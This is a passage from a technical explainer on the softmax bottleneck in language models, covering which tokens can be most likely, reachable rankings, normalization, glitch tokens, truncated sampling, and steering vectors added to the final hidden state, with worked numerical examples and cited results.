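The Helsinki models had such tokens at a width of 512 because trained vectors are not random. The affected tokens are rare and often end up with short vectors near the middle of the cloud. The outcome also depends on the random starting weights. In three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in those weights, the quick search left 3, 8 and 366 tokens for the exact test.

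However, a theorem in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) implies that two dimensions are enough for every token to be the most likely for some hidden state, if the token vectors are well placed. Spacing them evenly around a circle achieves this. Unlike the rank limit in the previous section, which tokens can be the most likely therefore depends more on how the vectors are arranged than on how many dimensions they have.

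### How many rankings are reachable

Width does set a hard limit on the number of ways in which a model can rank its whole vocabulary. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted them decades before language models had softmax layers. His illustration was an art judge who scores n paintings on d attributes and ranks them by a weighted sum, so that each choice of weights gives one ranking. If Q(n, d) is the number of possible rankings, then

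Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) Q(n − 1, d − 1)

with Q = 2 whenever n = 2 or d = 1. The formula assumes that the points have no special alignment, such as three on a line in the plane. For d ≥ n − 1 it gives all n! rankings, and below that it falls off fast. Ten tokens have 3,628,800 rankings, of which 2,903,040 are reachable at a width of 8, 128,288 at a width of 5 and 90 at a width of 2.

Cover also found that the fraction of rankings that are reachable equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 tails in n − 2 coin flips, where the coins' chances of heads are 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. For gpt-oss-120b, this means getting at least 198,207 heads when the expected number is about 11. Roughly 10^21,000 of about 10^979,000 rankings are reachable.

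The arrangement of the vectors affects which rankings are reachable, but not how many. Four points in the plane always have 12 reachable rankings out of 24. If they form a quadrilateral, each point comes first in some ranking. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, as juice does, it never comes first or last. Adding a bias that is not a combination of the columns of W raises the number of reachable rankings from 12 to 18.

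### What the final normalization changes

The test by Grivas and colleagues allows any hidden state h within a box, but the normalization step before the output layer can produce only some of those vectors. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that this step puts the hidden state on the surface of a sphere, which learned scaling factors then stretch into an ellipsoid.

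If the ellipsoid is centered on the origin and there is no output bias, normalization does not affect which tokens can be the most likely. Making h longer or shorter never changes the order of the logits, and the ellipsoid still has a point in every direction. Root-mean-square normalization only rescales, so its ellipsoid is centered on the origin. Normalization does limit every token's probability, including the probabilities of tokens at the corners. If h always has length 2, the probability of "east" cannot exceed 85.3%.

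LayerNorm, an older variant, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes one dimension, and usually adds a learned shift at the end. The shift adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, as an output bias would. With a bias, the most likely token depends on the length of h as well as its direction. "Inland" with a bias of 1 can be the most likely token only when h is within 1.41 of the origin, so it never is when the length is fixed at 2. A test that uses only W can therefore show that a token could be the most likely even though it never is in the running model.

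Normalizing the token vectors would have a much stronger effect than normalizing h. In a model without biases, if all rows of W had the same length and no two were identical, each token v would have the highest logit at h = w_v, so no token would be unargmaxable.

### Glitch tokens and newer models

In early 2023, researchers found that GPT models had great trouble repeating certain "glitch tokens", such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which had probably been absent from the training text. Stolen probability was an obvious possible explanation. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* scored the token vectors of GPT-J, an open model with a width of 4,096, against 3 million random hidden states. Of 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 known glitch tokens. With random vectors in place of the real ones, every token scored highest at least 16 times. But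 the 510 also included 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks that the model can presumably produce. Tokens that never scored highest in this test may still do so in a small region of hidden states that the random samples missed.

*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* applied a linear program to GPT-2 and reported a number of "unspeakable" tokens, where Grivas and colleagues had found none. The result from Grivas and colleagues is more reliable for the matrix itself, because they found an h for each token at which that token is the most likely. The post's author has also since warned that a bug in the code probably inflated the number. Part of the disagreement may come from normalization. The post includes a bias term, and since GPT-2 has no output bias, this is presumably the shift from its final LayerNorm.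 The post also describes a milder condition, "hard to speak", in which a token is not the most likely at h = w_v but is at some less obvious hidden state. If a token never occurred in training, the backbone was never trained to produce that state.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reran Grivas and colleagues' code on two more transformers and found no unargmaxable word. Nobody appears to have published results of the exact test for a model from 2025 or 2026. Anyone with a model's weights could run it, and Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a closed model's outputs are enough in principle.

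The closest recent evidence is about reserved tokens. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified form of training, that the vectors of tokens absent from the data drift together once the model gives them low enough probability. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 deliberately unused tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 1,152, the average cosine similarity between their vectors is 0.78 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.09 for tokens in use. In the largest model, which has a width of 5,376, the averages are 0.24 and 0.01. These 99 tokens are natural candidates to test for unargmaxability, but the similarities don't show that any of them is unargmaxable, because vectors that lie close together can still all be corners of the hull.

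### Winning, capped probability and sampling

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, never produces an unargmaxable one. Sampling can, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. In the right context, sampling produces "inland" almost a quarter of the time. Changing the temperature does not raise the maximum probability "inland" can reach, because it only rescales h. Sampling rules such as top-p can exclude low-probability tokens, whether or not their vectors are inside the hull.

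A token whose probability is capped can still be the most likely. With a bias of 1, "inland" can never exceed 46.9%, yet it is the most likely token at some hidden states. When h is normalized to a fixed length, every token's probability has a cap, even for tokens that are very often the most likely.

Being unargmaxable is the strictest of these limits on control. Prompts, steering vectors and further training of the backbone all act through h, so none of them can make an unargmaxable token the most likely while W and the biases stay fixed. The limit rarely matters for ordinary behavior, because any token that greedy decoding has produced even once can be the most likely, and that includes the usual opening words of refusals, agreements and apologies.

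This limit could matter to a developer who wants to give a reserved token a new meaning. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on logic puzzles, it reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps when the puzzles' symbols were letters or adjectives, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. They trained all the weights, including the token vectors. If they had frozen the matrix of token vectors, W, a reserved token whose vector lay inside the convex hull of the others could never have become the most likely token, however long they trained the model.

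## How many tokens can be given the right probabilities at once

A language model can produce almost none of the possible next-token distributions or rankings of its vocabulary. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proves that, as long as d is at most half of V, the share of rankings a model can produce shrinks faster than any exponential in d. Language models can still predict text well because nearly all of the perhaps 200,000 tokens in a vocabulary are implausible in any given context. To predict well, a model mostly needs to give the few plausible tokens the right probabilities and keep the total probability of the others small.

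The effective support size, the exponential of the entropy, measures how many tokens are plausible. It equals k when k tokens are equally likely and the rest have no probability. It is below 1.3 in half of the contexts in Izzo's sample of the Pile. In other contexts it reaches the hundreds. How large k can get before the output layer fails depends heavily on how the token vectors in W are arranged.

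### One token

Godey and Artzi proved that two dimensions are enough for k = 1 if W is suitable. For example, the token vectors can be spaced evenly around a circle, as in the discussion of unargmaxable tokens, with h pointing at token v. When h has length zero, p(v) is 1/V, and as h gets longer, p(v) rises steadily toward 100%, so some length gives exactly the right value.

The tokens' positions on the circle then determine the other probabilities. If v gets 60%, its two neighbors get about 19% each, whether or not they make sense in the context. The construction also needs extremely long hidden states. With 200,000 token vectors of length 1, giving one token 99% takes a hidden state about 11 billion units long. No real network works like this, but the construction shows that low rank alone does not prevent confident predictions.

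Low rank limits models that average probabilities much more than models that add up logits. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) compares transformers with hidden Markov models, an older kind of language model that predicts with a weighted average of d fixed distributions. A token can get more than 50% in the average only if at least one of the distributions gives it more than 50%, and each distribution can do that for only one token. So at most d tokens can ever get more than 50%, however many contexts there are. Giving the hidden Markov model a linear map and a softmax as its output layer made it perform about as well as a transformer on the Penn Treebank.

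### Any k tokens

Suppose that k tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but if those k tokens share the highest logit at some h, scaling up h brings the probabilities of the others as close to zero as needed. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman prove in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that there is a W that allows this for every set of k tokens if and only if d is at least 2k (provided that V is at least 2k + 2). At a width of 4,096, the best possible W can therefore single out any 2,048 tokens.

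A smaller width fails because the token probabilities satisfy fixed relations, Σ c_v log p(v) = 0, where the numbers c_v add up to zero. Moving the terms with negative c_v to the other side turns each relation into an equality between two weighted products of probabilities, such as p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man). If every token on one side is likely, the probabilities on the other side cannot all be near zero, and none of them can be exactly zero. W can therefore single out every set of k tokens only if each side of every relation has more than k tokens. But any d + 2 tokens satisfy some relation, and its smaller side has at most (d + 2)/2 tokens, so k is at most d/2.

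The two earlier examples are the worst cases of this rule. Juice is the only word on one side of its relation, so the model cannot make it more likely than every other word. The parallelogram has two words on each side, so the model cannot make king and woman both more likely than all the other words.

Zucchet and colleagues state the argument in terms of polytopes, which are flat-sided solids in any number of dimensions. The convex hull of the token vectors is a polytope, and a set of tokens can share the highest logit exactly when their vectors are the corners of one of its faces (an edge, for two tokens). A polytope is k-neighborly if every k of its corners form a face. A cube is not 2-neighborly, because no edge joins its opposite corners. In three dimensions, no polytope with five or more corners has an edge between every pair, but in four dimensions such polytopes exist with any number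 of corners, which is the case k = 2, d = 4 of the theorem.

The solids that achieve this are called cyclic polytopes. Give each token a number t and the vector (t, t², …, t^d). Its logit is then a polynomial in t, with the coordinates of h as coefficients:

w · h = h₁t + h₂t² + … + h_d t^d

Singling out k tokens requires a polynomial that is highest at exactly their values of t. Multiplying the squares (t − t_j)² for those tokens and negating the result gives a polynomial of degree 2k that is zero at each t_j and negative everywhere else. For example, suppose d = 4, six tokens have t from 1 to 6, and tokens 2 and 5 should be the likely ones. The polynomial −(t − 2)²(t − 5)² corresponds to h = (140, −69, 14, −1), apart from a constant that doesn't affect the softmax's output.

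| Token (t) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit minus 100 | −16 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −16 |
| Probability | 0.0% | 49.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| Probability if h₁ is 1% too large | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 98.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling h would bring tokens 2 and 5 to 49.98% each. The same width is also enough to give the chosen tokens unequal probabilities. Any d of these vectors are linearly independent, so one can add a second vector to h that sets the ratios among the chosen tokens, and then lengthen h, keeping the second vector fixed, until the other tokens have negligible probability.

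The last row of the table shows the construction's weakness, which is that an error of 1% in one coordinate turns an even split into near certainty. A backbone produces h by a long computation and won't reliably reach the precision needed, especially in thousands of dimensions, where the gaps between chosen and unchosen tokens become tiny.

Zucchet and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which allows for errors in the hidden state h. If the token vectors are random and d is at least some constant times k log(V/k), then for every set of k tokens there is an h that gives nearly the right distribution, even when h is slightly off. The theorem does not specify the constant, and it shows that the extra logarithm is sufficient but not that it is necessary. The tolerable error, as a fraction of the length of h, shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so four times as many plausible tokens require about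 twice the precision.

### Random token vectors

Random vectors are a more realistic benchmark than a cyclic polytope because they need no special arrangement. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a randomly initialized W can give the top m tokens accurate probabilities for rather large m. They support this result with experiments on random and trained matrices, and also bound how many probabilities any trained W could specify. They therefore doubt that the bottleneck significantly limits language models.

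A LessWrong post, *neural networks learn bloom filters*, summarizes the proof. For a randomly chosen set of tokens, Basri and Jacobs solve for the h that lies in the span of those tokens' vectors and gives them all the same logit. They then show, under some simplifying assumptions, that every other token probably has a lower logit.

A rough calculation indicates how large the set can be. Let the token vectors be random with length 1, and let h be the shortest vector that gives k chosen tokens the logit ℓ. The logits of the other tokens then scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about ℓ√(k/(d − k)), and the highest of V such numbers is about √(2 log V) standard deviations above zero. The chosen tokens come out on top if

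k < d / (1 + 2 log V)

For d = 4,096 and V = 200,000, this gives about 160 tokens, which is far below 2,048 but much more than most contexts need. Small sets are easy to give the right probabilities. For example, to give ten tokens nearly 10% each, h has to be about 47 units long, and less than 1% of the probability goes to the other 199,990 tokens.

Even if a suitable h exists, a backbone may not be able to compute it. According to the LessWrong post, trained networks probably don't use the hidden states in Basri and Jacobs' proof, because finding one requires inverting a matrix that depends on the chosen tokens. The post instead describes a small network with one hidden layer, trained to take a weighted sum of k token vectors and give those k tokens equal probability. The network learned something close to a Bloom filter, a method for storing a set compactly. Each token has a small random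 set of positions in a list, and the network marks the positions of all k tokens. A token gets the full logit only if all its positions are marked.

Such a network usually produces a nearly perfect distribution, but occasionally the marked positions happen to cover the code of an unrelated token, which then gets as much probability as the intended tokens. The standard formula for Bloom filters gives about one such error for 160 tokens at a width of 4,096, so the method can handle about as many tokens as the calculation above gave. The network is tiny, and its author says there is no evidence that large language models work this way, but it does show that gradient descent can find a robust solution without anyone designing W.

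### Trained token vectors

The vectors of a trained model are neither random nor optimally spaced, and an earlier paper drew a more pessimistic conclusion from this. Working with models such as GPT-2, Chang and McCallum (2022) argued that a single hidden state cannot be close to the vectors of all plausible next words if the vectors of other words lie between them. In the jester's context, those other words are queen and man.

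How much a third token interferes with two likely ones depends on how far its vector is from their midpoint. Let a and b be two likely tokens with equal logits, and let the third token have the vector (w_a + w_b)/2 + δ. Its logit differs from theirs by δ · h, so making it a hundred times less likely than either requires δ · h = −4.6. If h is at most 20 units long, as in Chang and McCallum's estimate for the parallelogram, δ must be at least 0.23 units long. Random vectors of length 1 in a wide space are nearly at right angles to one another, which makes δ about 1.2 units long, well above this minimum. But training pulls the vectors of related words together, so a word's vector can easily lie close to the midpoint of two others.

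Much of the disagreement comes down to which W and which sets of tokens each result covers:

| Result | Token vectors | Which tokens it covers | How many at d = 4,096 and V = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godey and Artzi | Best possible | Any single token | 1 (d = 2 is enough) |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Best possible | Every set of k | 2,048 |
| Rough calculation after Basri and Jacobs | Random | Most sets of k | About 160 |
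| Chang and McCallum | Trained, with an exact parallelogram | The two opposite corners | Fails at 2 |

All four claims can be true at once. Some W can single out any 2,048 tokens, but gradient descent may not find that W. A trained W with one bad pair may still handle most other pairs correctly. A set of ten tokens drawn at random from 200,000 will almost never contain two opposite corners of a parallelogram, so tests on random sets can succeed even if the model fails on king and woman. But the plausible tokens in real text tend to be related in meaning or grammar, and so are the words most likely to interfere with them. A fair test of a trained W would therefore use sets of tokens that are plausible together in real contexts.

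The theorems require W to work for every possible set of k tokens, including meaningless ones such as a comma, "Tuesday" and part of a Russian verb. Real text needs only a tiny fraction of those sets, and training can arrange W to suit them. If a thousand first names are plausible after the same phrases, their vectors can share a component, and moving h along that component raises all their logits together. This works even if k is much larger than d/2, but it stops working when a context needs an unusual combination, such as half of those names and none of the others.

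Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the width of the hidden state matters more when many tokens are plausible. They trained small transformers, with 4 million parameters in the standard version, on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous two. They generated the text using word frequencies from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, so they knew the true distribution in every context. Among contexts that occurred equally often, predictions were worse when more words were plausible. The models consistently gave some probability to words that never came next in the data. Widening the hidden state clearly improved predictions in ambiguous contexts but left them almost unchanged in contexts with only one possible next word. This agrees with the theorem, but a wider hidden state also passes more of the training signal to the backbone, and the experiment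 does not separate the two effects.

### Why the errors fall mostly on unlikely tokens

In a well-arranged W, every relation between token probabilities has many tokens on both sides. If only twenty tokens are plausible, each side includes hundreds or thousands of implausible ones. The plausible tokens can then have exactly the right probabilities, with any errors limited to the probabilities of the implausible ones.

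Training favors this outcome because errors on rare tokens barely affect cross-entropy. Giving a token a probability of 40% when the true probability is 50% raises cross-entropy about 300 times as much as giving a token ten times its true probability of 1 in 100,000. When the hidden state cannot give every token the right probability at once, the loss is usually lowest when the errors fall on rare tokens.

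*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain why models write better text when sampling cuts off unlikely tokens, as top-p does. Suppose the model never gives a token less than exp(−δ) times its true probability. Any excess probability on one token must come from the others, which together can lose at most a fraction 1 − exp(−δ) of their true probability. So no token's predicted probability can exceed its true probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ), and a token predicted above that threshold must have a true probability above zero.

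The theorem is correct, but its condition is far too strict for real models to meet. Finlayson and colleagues used fixed thresholds of 0.0003 to 0.0009 in their tests. For the guarantee to hold at 0.0009, the model could not underestimate any token's probability by more than 0.09% of its true value. The theorem is therefore at best an idealized account of why discarding low-probability tokens works.

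Truncating the tail also frees the probabilities from the relations that W imposes, because those relations involve logarithms and zero has no logarithm. Finlayson and colleagues computed the rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probabilities over more and more contexts. The rank leveled off at 1,600, the model's hidden width, but with truncation it kept growing far beyond that. They suggest that high-rank output layers may have seemed unnecessary because nearly everyone samples with truncation.

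But a threshold can only remove the least likely tokens. In the three-token model with "cold", "warm" and "hot", the best fit to the text about the shower gives each word a probability of one third, so no threshold can remove "warm" without removing the other two.

### Using W to decide which tokens are safe to sample

Finlayson and colleagues designed a sampling rule that identifies tokens whose true probability must be positive. If the model has found the best fit p̂, the true distribution must be among the distributions p with the same average token vector as p̂, of which there are usually infinitely many. If all of them give token i a positive probability, then its true probability is positive, however small p̂(i) is. If some give it zero, the model may have given i probability only because the output matrix W forced it to. The rule adds the condition that no true probability exceeds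 exp(δ) times the predicted one. A linear program then checks whether any distribution with p(i) = 0 meets all the conditions. If one does, the system rejects token i and draws again.

In the shower example, let exp(δ) be 1.9, so that no true probability can exceed 63.3%. The distributions with the right average have the form (x, 1 − 2x, x), where the middle entry is the probability of "warm". One of them is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which gives "warm" zero probability, so the rule rejects it. The only one that gives "cold" or "hot" zero probability is (0, 1, 0), which breaks the 63.3% limit, so the rule accepts both words. The system then picks "cold" half the time and "hot" half the time, which is closer to the true 45%, 10% and 45% than one third each. However, the model makes the same uniform prediction for a text after which "warm" is right 90% of the time. There the rule would reject the correct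 word, because 90% is above the limit and the assumption about δ is therefore false.

For GPT-2 XL and the prompt "Taylor", the rule rejects "Sw", which has a probability of 0.22%, and accepts " Hanson" and " Hicks", which have about 0.17% each. Finlayson and colleagues think "Sw" gets its probability because its vector is similar to that of "Swift", the most likely continuation. The rule does not detect factual errors, though. After "The capital of Ghana is", the model assigns 99% to "Acc" (the start of Accra). Ordinary truncation leaves only that token, while the new rule also accepts "Kum", presumably the start of Kumasi, another Ghanaian city.

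Solving the full linear program took around a minute even with commercial software, which is too slow for generating text at scale. Finlayson and colleagues therefore replaced the hundreds of conditions on the average vector with the 20 most important ones, which cut the time to about a second. Tokens above the usual threshold need no check, so the average time was about 0.1 seconds per token.

They tested the rule on the four sizes of GPT-2, which continued 5,000 excerpts from web pages, and scored the results with MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. The comparison was with eta sampling, which sets its threshold according to the entropy of the prediction. They tuned both rules to reject the same share of tokens in human text. With the settings that worked best for each model, no rule won at every size. With stricter settings, which leave few tokens to choose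 from, the new rule won each time:

| GPT-2 size | Eta sampling | With the check based on W |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Medium | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Large | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| XL | 87.1 | 89.6 |

Under the strict setting, human judges were almost evenly split, preferring the new rule in 48% of comparisons and eta sampling in 47%. Under a looser setting, they preferred the new rule in 43% and eta sampling in 38%, and the rest were ties.

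MAUVE rose for GPT-2 XL as the researchers put back more of the conditions they had dropped. This is the most telling result, because it shows that W contains information about which tokens the model overrates. It is less certain how much of the overrating comes from the bottleneck, since the method assumes that the model has found the best possible h in each context. Izzo's fits to the Pile suggest that trained models are far from doing so.

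### When unlikely tokens matter

In some contexts, the unlikely tokens together hold most of the probability. After "My name is", GPT-2 XL gives its top choice, " David", only 1.1%, and the token ranked 1,156th still has 0.013%. There may well be more than a thousand reasonable continuations. GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600, so even with the best possible W, it could single out any given set of tokens only if the set had 800 or fewer. To cover more names than that, the model depends on names behaving as a group.

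Small errors also add up over a long response. If 0.1% of the probability at each step is on tokens that make no sense, a response of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Truncation mostly prevents this, but it also removes rare tokens that do make sense.

For a developer who cares about rare behavior, the probability of the unwanted token matters, not the average quality of the predictions. Suppose a harmful answer begins with a particular token that should come up once in 100,000 requests, and the model gives it ten times that probability. The loss hardly changes, but the expected number of times the token comes up in a million requests rises from 10 to 100.

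The same holds for desirable behavior that is rare at first. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that earn a high reward, but it can only strengthen what the model samples, as Zucchet and colleagues point out. Methods that draw many answers and keep the best one also depend on those answers being varied. If a good opening has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model gives it 1 in 100,000, a run that draws 1,000 responses to the prompt has a 1% chance of producing it even once, compared with 63% if the model gave it the right probability.

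## What adding a vector to the final hidden state does to the probabilities

The simplest way to steer a language model is to add the same vector δ to the final hidden state at every step. The effect on the next-token probabilities follows exactly from the softmax, regardless of how the backbone computes the hidden state.

### Every token gets a fixed multiplier

Adding δ to h changes the logit of token v from w_v · h to w_v · h + w_v · δ. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so the new probability is

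p′(v) = p(v) exp(w_v · δ) / Σ_u p(u) exp(w_u · δ)

Each token's probability gets a multiplier, exp(w_v · δ), that depends on the token's vector and on δ but not on the text. The denominator does depend on the text, but it is the same for all tokens and cancels when one compares two of them:

p′(a) / p′(b) = exp((w_a − w_b) · δ) × p(a) / p(b)

The odds between two tokens therefore change by the same factor in every context.

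Suppose that an email assistant has a hidden width of 2 and four possible opening words, and that its developer wants it to write "Hi" instead of "Hello". The vectors of these two words differ by (2, 0), so δ = (2, 0) is an obvious choice. In a context with h = (−1, 0.5), it has this effect:

| Token | Vector w_v | Before | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | (−1, 1) | 83.1% | 0.14 | 5.4% |
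| Hi | (1, 1) | 11.2% | 7.4 | 39.9% |
| Thanks | (2, −1) | 1.5% | 54.6 | 39.9% |
| Welcome | (1, −1) | 4.1% | 7.4 | 14.7% |

"Hi" is now seven times as likely as "Hello", when before it was one-seventh as likely. But the vector for "Thanks" extends even further in the direction of δ, so "Thanks" has become as likely as "Hi", which is a large off-target change.

For a small δ, the change in a token's probability is approximately

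p(v) (w_v − w̄) · δ, where w̄ = Σ_u p(u) w_u

The vector w̄ is the average token vector under the current probabilities. A token gains probability if its vector extends further along δ than the average does. The change in its probability is also proportional to p(v), so a rare token gains little when δ is small, even if its multiplier is the largest. Here w̄ is (−0.65, 0.89). With δ = (0.1, 0), "Hello" loses 2.9 percentage points, while "Hi" gains 1.9, "Welcome" 0.7 and "Thanks" 0.4. A developer who tested the vector only at this strength would miss the problem with "Thanks".

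As δ gets longer, the average moves along δ, and each token's probability rises only until the average passes that token. In this context, no multiple of this δ raises "Hi" above 42.8%, which it reaches when δ is about (1.56, 0). Beyond that length, "Hi" becomes less likely as "Thanks" approaches 100%.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that this rise and fall is the normal pattern in a simplified model that fits its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the average hidden state of texts about a concept minus the average for other texts. Only tokens with the largest multiplier rise throughout, and only those with the smallest fall throughout. In this model, tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones, which leaves a range of strengths where steering works well. This order depends on the assumption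 that only the concept's own tokens become more likely in texts about it. "Thanks" violates that assumption, as would any unrelated word that often occurs in such texts.

Their theory also implies that adding any such vector raises the average cross-entropy, by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the vector's length when the vector is short. This follows from the assumption of a perfect fit, since any change to perfect predictions makes them worse. A real model's predictions have errors, and a small δ could correct some of them. However, the learned shift at the end of LayerNorm is already a vector added in every context, and training tunes it to minimize cross-entropy, so models with such a shift have little left to gain from adding δ.

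### One context compared with all contexts

In a single context, adding a vector to the final hidden state can produce any distribution that the output layer can produce. If h₁ produces one distribution and h₂ another, then adding δ = h₂ − h₁ to h₁ produces the second distribution exactly. Using the same δ in all contexts adds a further restriction.

Suppose a model opens its refusals with "Sorry" and its other answers with "Sure", and all other first tokens have negligible probability. It refuses a certain harmful request 10% of the time, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 9. Raising this to 90% takes a vector that multiplies the odds by 81. Adding the same vector also raises the refusal rate on harmless requests, from 0.1% to 7.5% for one request, or from 0.001% to 0.08% for another. A fixed vector can therefore work well if the model already separates the two kinds of request by a wide margin,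 but it cannot widen that margin, because it multiplies the odds by 81 in both cases.

More generally, let p(v | x) be the model's probability for token v in context x, and p*(v | x) the probability that the developer wants. A single vector δ achieves the target in all contexts exactly when

log(p*(v | x) / p(v | x)) = w_v · δ + c(x)

for every token and every context. The number c(x) may vary with the context but not with the token.

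A target must meet two conditions to pass this test. First, apart from the constant, the log-ratios must be the same list of V numbers in every context, so the target amounts to adding a fixed bias to each token's logit. Second, that list must lie in the span of the columns of W, again up to a constant. Most lists of biases fail the second condition because a steering vector has only d numbers, far fewer than the V − 1 differences between biases.

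Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, point out that a steering vector is equivalent to a fixed bias for each word, and they give an example of a target that no such bias can reach. In the example, a model always writes "AB", and the target is to write "AB" and "BA" equally often. To see why a fixed bias fails, suppose that the model starts with A only 99% of the time and then switches to the other letter 99% of the time. To make A and B equally likely as the first letter, a vector has to multiply the odds of B against A by 99. After a first B, the same vector lowers the odds of A against B from 99:1 to 1:1, so half of the strings that start with B continue as "BB", which the target excludes.

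If some hidden state h*(x) produces the target distribution in each context, adding one vector is enough when h*(x) − h(x) is the same in every context. Differences along any direction in which all token vectors extend equally far can be ignored, because moving h that way doesn't change the probabilities. A developer who has fine-tuned the backbone while keeping W fixed can check this by subtracting the old hidden states from the new ones and seeing how much the differences vary.

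### When one vector maximizes a reward

Developers often specify the behavior they want through a reward for each response. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the original model. (The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another.) The penalty keeps the new model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give the solution for language models, which is another reweighting of the original probabilities:

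p*(v | x) = p(v | x) exp(Q(x, v) / β) / Σ_u p(u | x) exp(Q(x, u) / β)

When the reward r comes at the end of the response, Q(x, v) = β log E[exp(r / β)], where E is the average over the responses the original model would write after x and v. A token becomes more likely if it tends to lead to highly rewarded responses.

Inserting this solution into the test gives the condition under which one steering vector achieves the optimum:

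Q(x, v) = β (w_v · δ) + c(x)

The advantage of one token over another must be the same in every context, and it must be a linear function of the tokens' vectors. Rewards for one-token responses can meet both conditions if they depend only on the token. For example, a reward that lowers the score of one label in a classification task meets them if some δ affects only that label.

A reward for correct answers fails the condition. Suppose each answer is one token, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.5. After "2 + 2 =", the optimum multiplies the odds of "4" against "5" by exp(2), or about 7.4. After "2 + 3 =", it divides those odds by 7.4. Adding a fixed vector multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases, so it cannot produce both changes.

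In longer responses, even a simple ban on certain words doesn't meet the condition exactly, because a harmless word has a low Q in contexts where it often leads to a banned word and a normal Q in other contexts. A fixed vector could still come close if most of the reward depends on the banned words themselves.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use the same relation in reverse, Q(x, v) = β log(p*(v | x) / p(v | x)) + V(x), where V(x) is the value of the context. They train a model by treating its log-ratios as estimates of Q. If training leaves W unchanged, the log-ratio in context x is w_v · δ(x) plus a constant, where δ(x) is the change in the hidden state. Fine-tuning the backbone is therefore equivalent to steering with a different vector in each context. Even then, the model can represent only values of Q that W can express in this form.

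Zhou and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a separate network to estimate the rewards that follow each token, then compute Q from those estimates. In their experiments, a network with 1 billion parameters was enough to guide a model with 70 billion. Unlike a fixed vector, the network provides a different correction in each context.

### Why adding a probe direction leaks probability

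Many steering vectors come from a linear probe, a vector g chosen so that its dot product with the final hidden state h, g · h, indicates how strongly a concept is present. With a logistic probe, the estimated probability that the concept is present is σ(g · h + b), where σ is the logistic function and b is a constant. The usual method adds a multiple of g to h, because this is the shortest shift that raises g · h by a given amount.

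Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that the length of the shift is the wrong thing to minimize. Two shifts of equal length can have very different effects on the probabilities, and many hidden states have the same score. In the email example, the share of "Hi" among the two greetings is σ(2h₁), where h₁ is the first coordinate of h, so g = (2, 0) is a perfect probe. Every hidden state with h₁ = 1 gives "Hi" the same 88% share:

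| Hidden state | Hello | Hi | Thanks | Welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering: (−1, 0.5) | 83.1% | 11.2% | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| After adding g: (1, 0.5) | 5.4% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 14.7% |
| After dual steering: (1, 2) | 11.2% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 1.5% |

Adding g leads to the nearest such state, where "Thanks" and "Welcome" have a combined probability of 54.6%. At (1, 2), their combined probability is 5.7%, the same as before steering.

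Dual steering, the method that Park and colleagues propose, chooses the state that changes the probabilities least. Among all hidden states with the desired score, it looks for the one whose distribution p′ has the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution p, that is, the smallest Σ p(v) log(p(v) / p′(v)). Their theorem shows that at this state the average token vector is

w̄′ = w̄ + t g

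for some number t. Ordinary steering adds the probe vector to h, while dual steering adds it to the average token vector. In the example, the average moves from (−0.65, 0.89) to (0.82, 0.89), exactly in the direction of g.

The proof uses the gradient of the divergence with respect to the new hidden state h′. This gradient is w̄′ − w̄, because the divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on h′. The states with the desired score form a flat surface perpendicular to g. At the minimum on that surface, the gradient has no component along the surface, so it is parallel to g.

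### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem also covers off-target changes. It represents a concept as pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "maintain" and "maintains" for the third person. In the off-target distribution, each pair counts as a single item and all other tokens stay as they are. Ideal steering would move probability only within pairs, leaving this distribution unchanged.

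If every pair divides its probability in the same proportion, the KL divergence splits into two parts:

total divergence = m × (divergence of the concept) + (off-target divergence)

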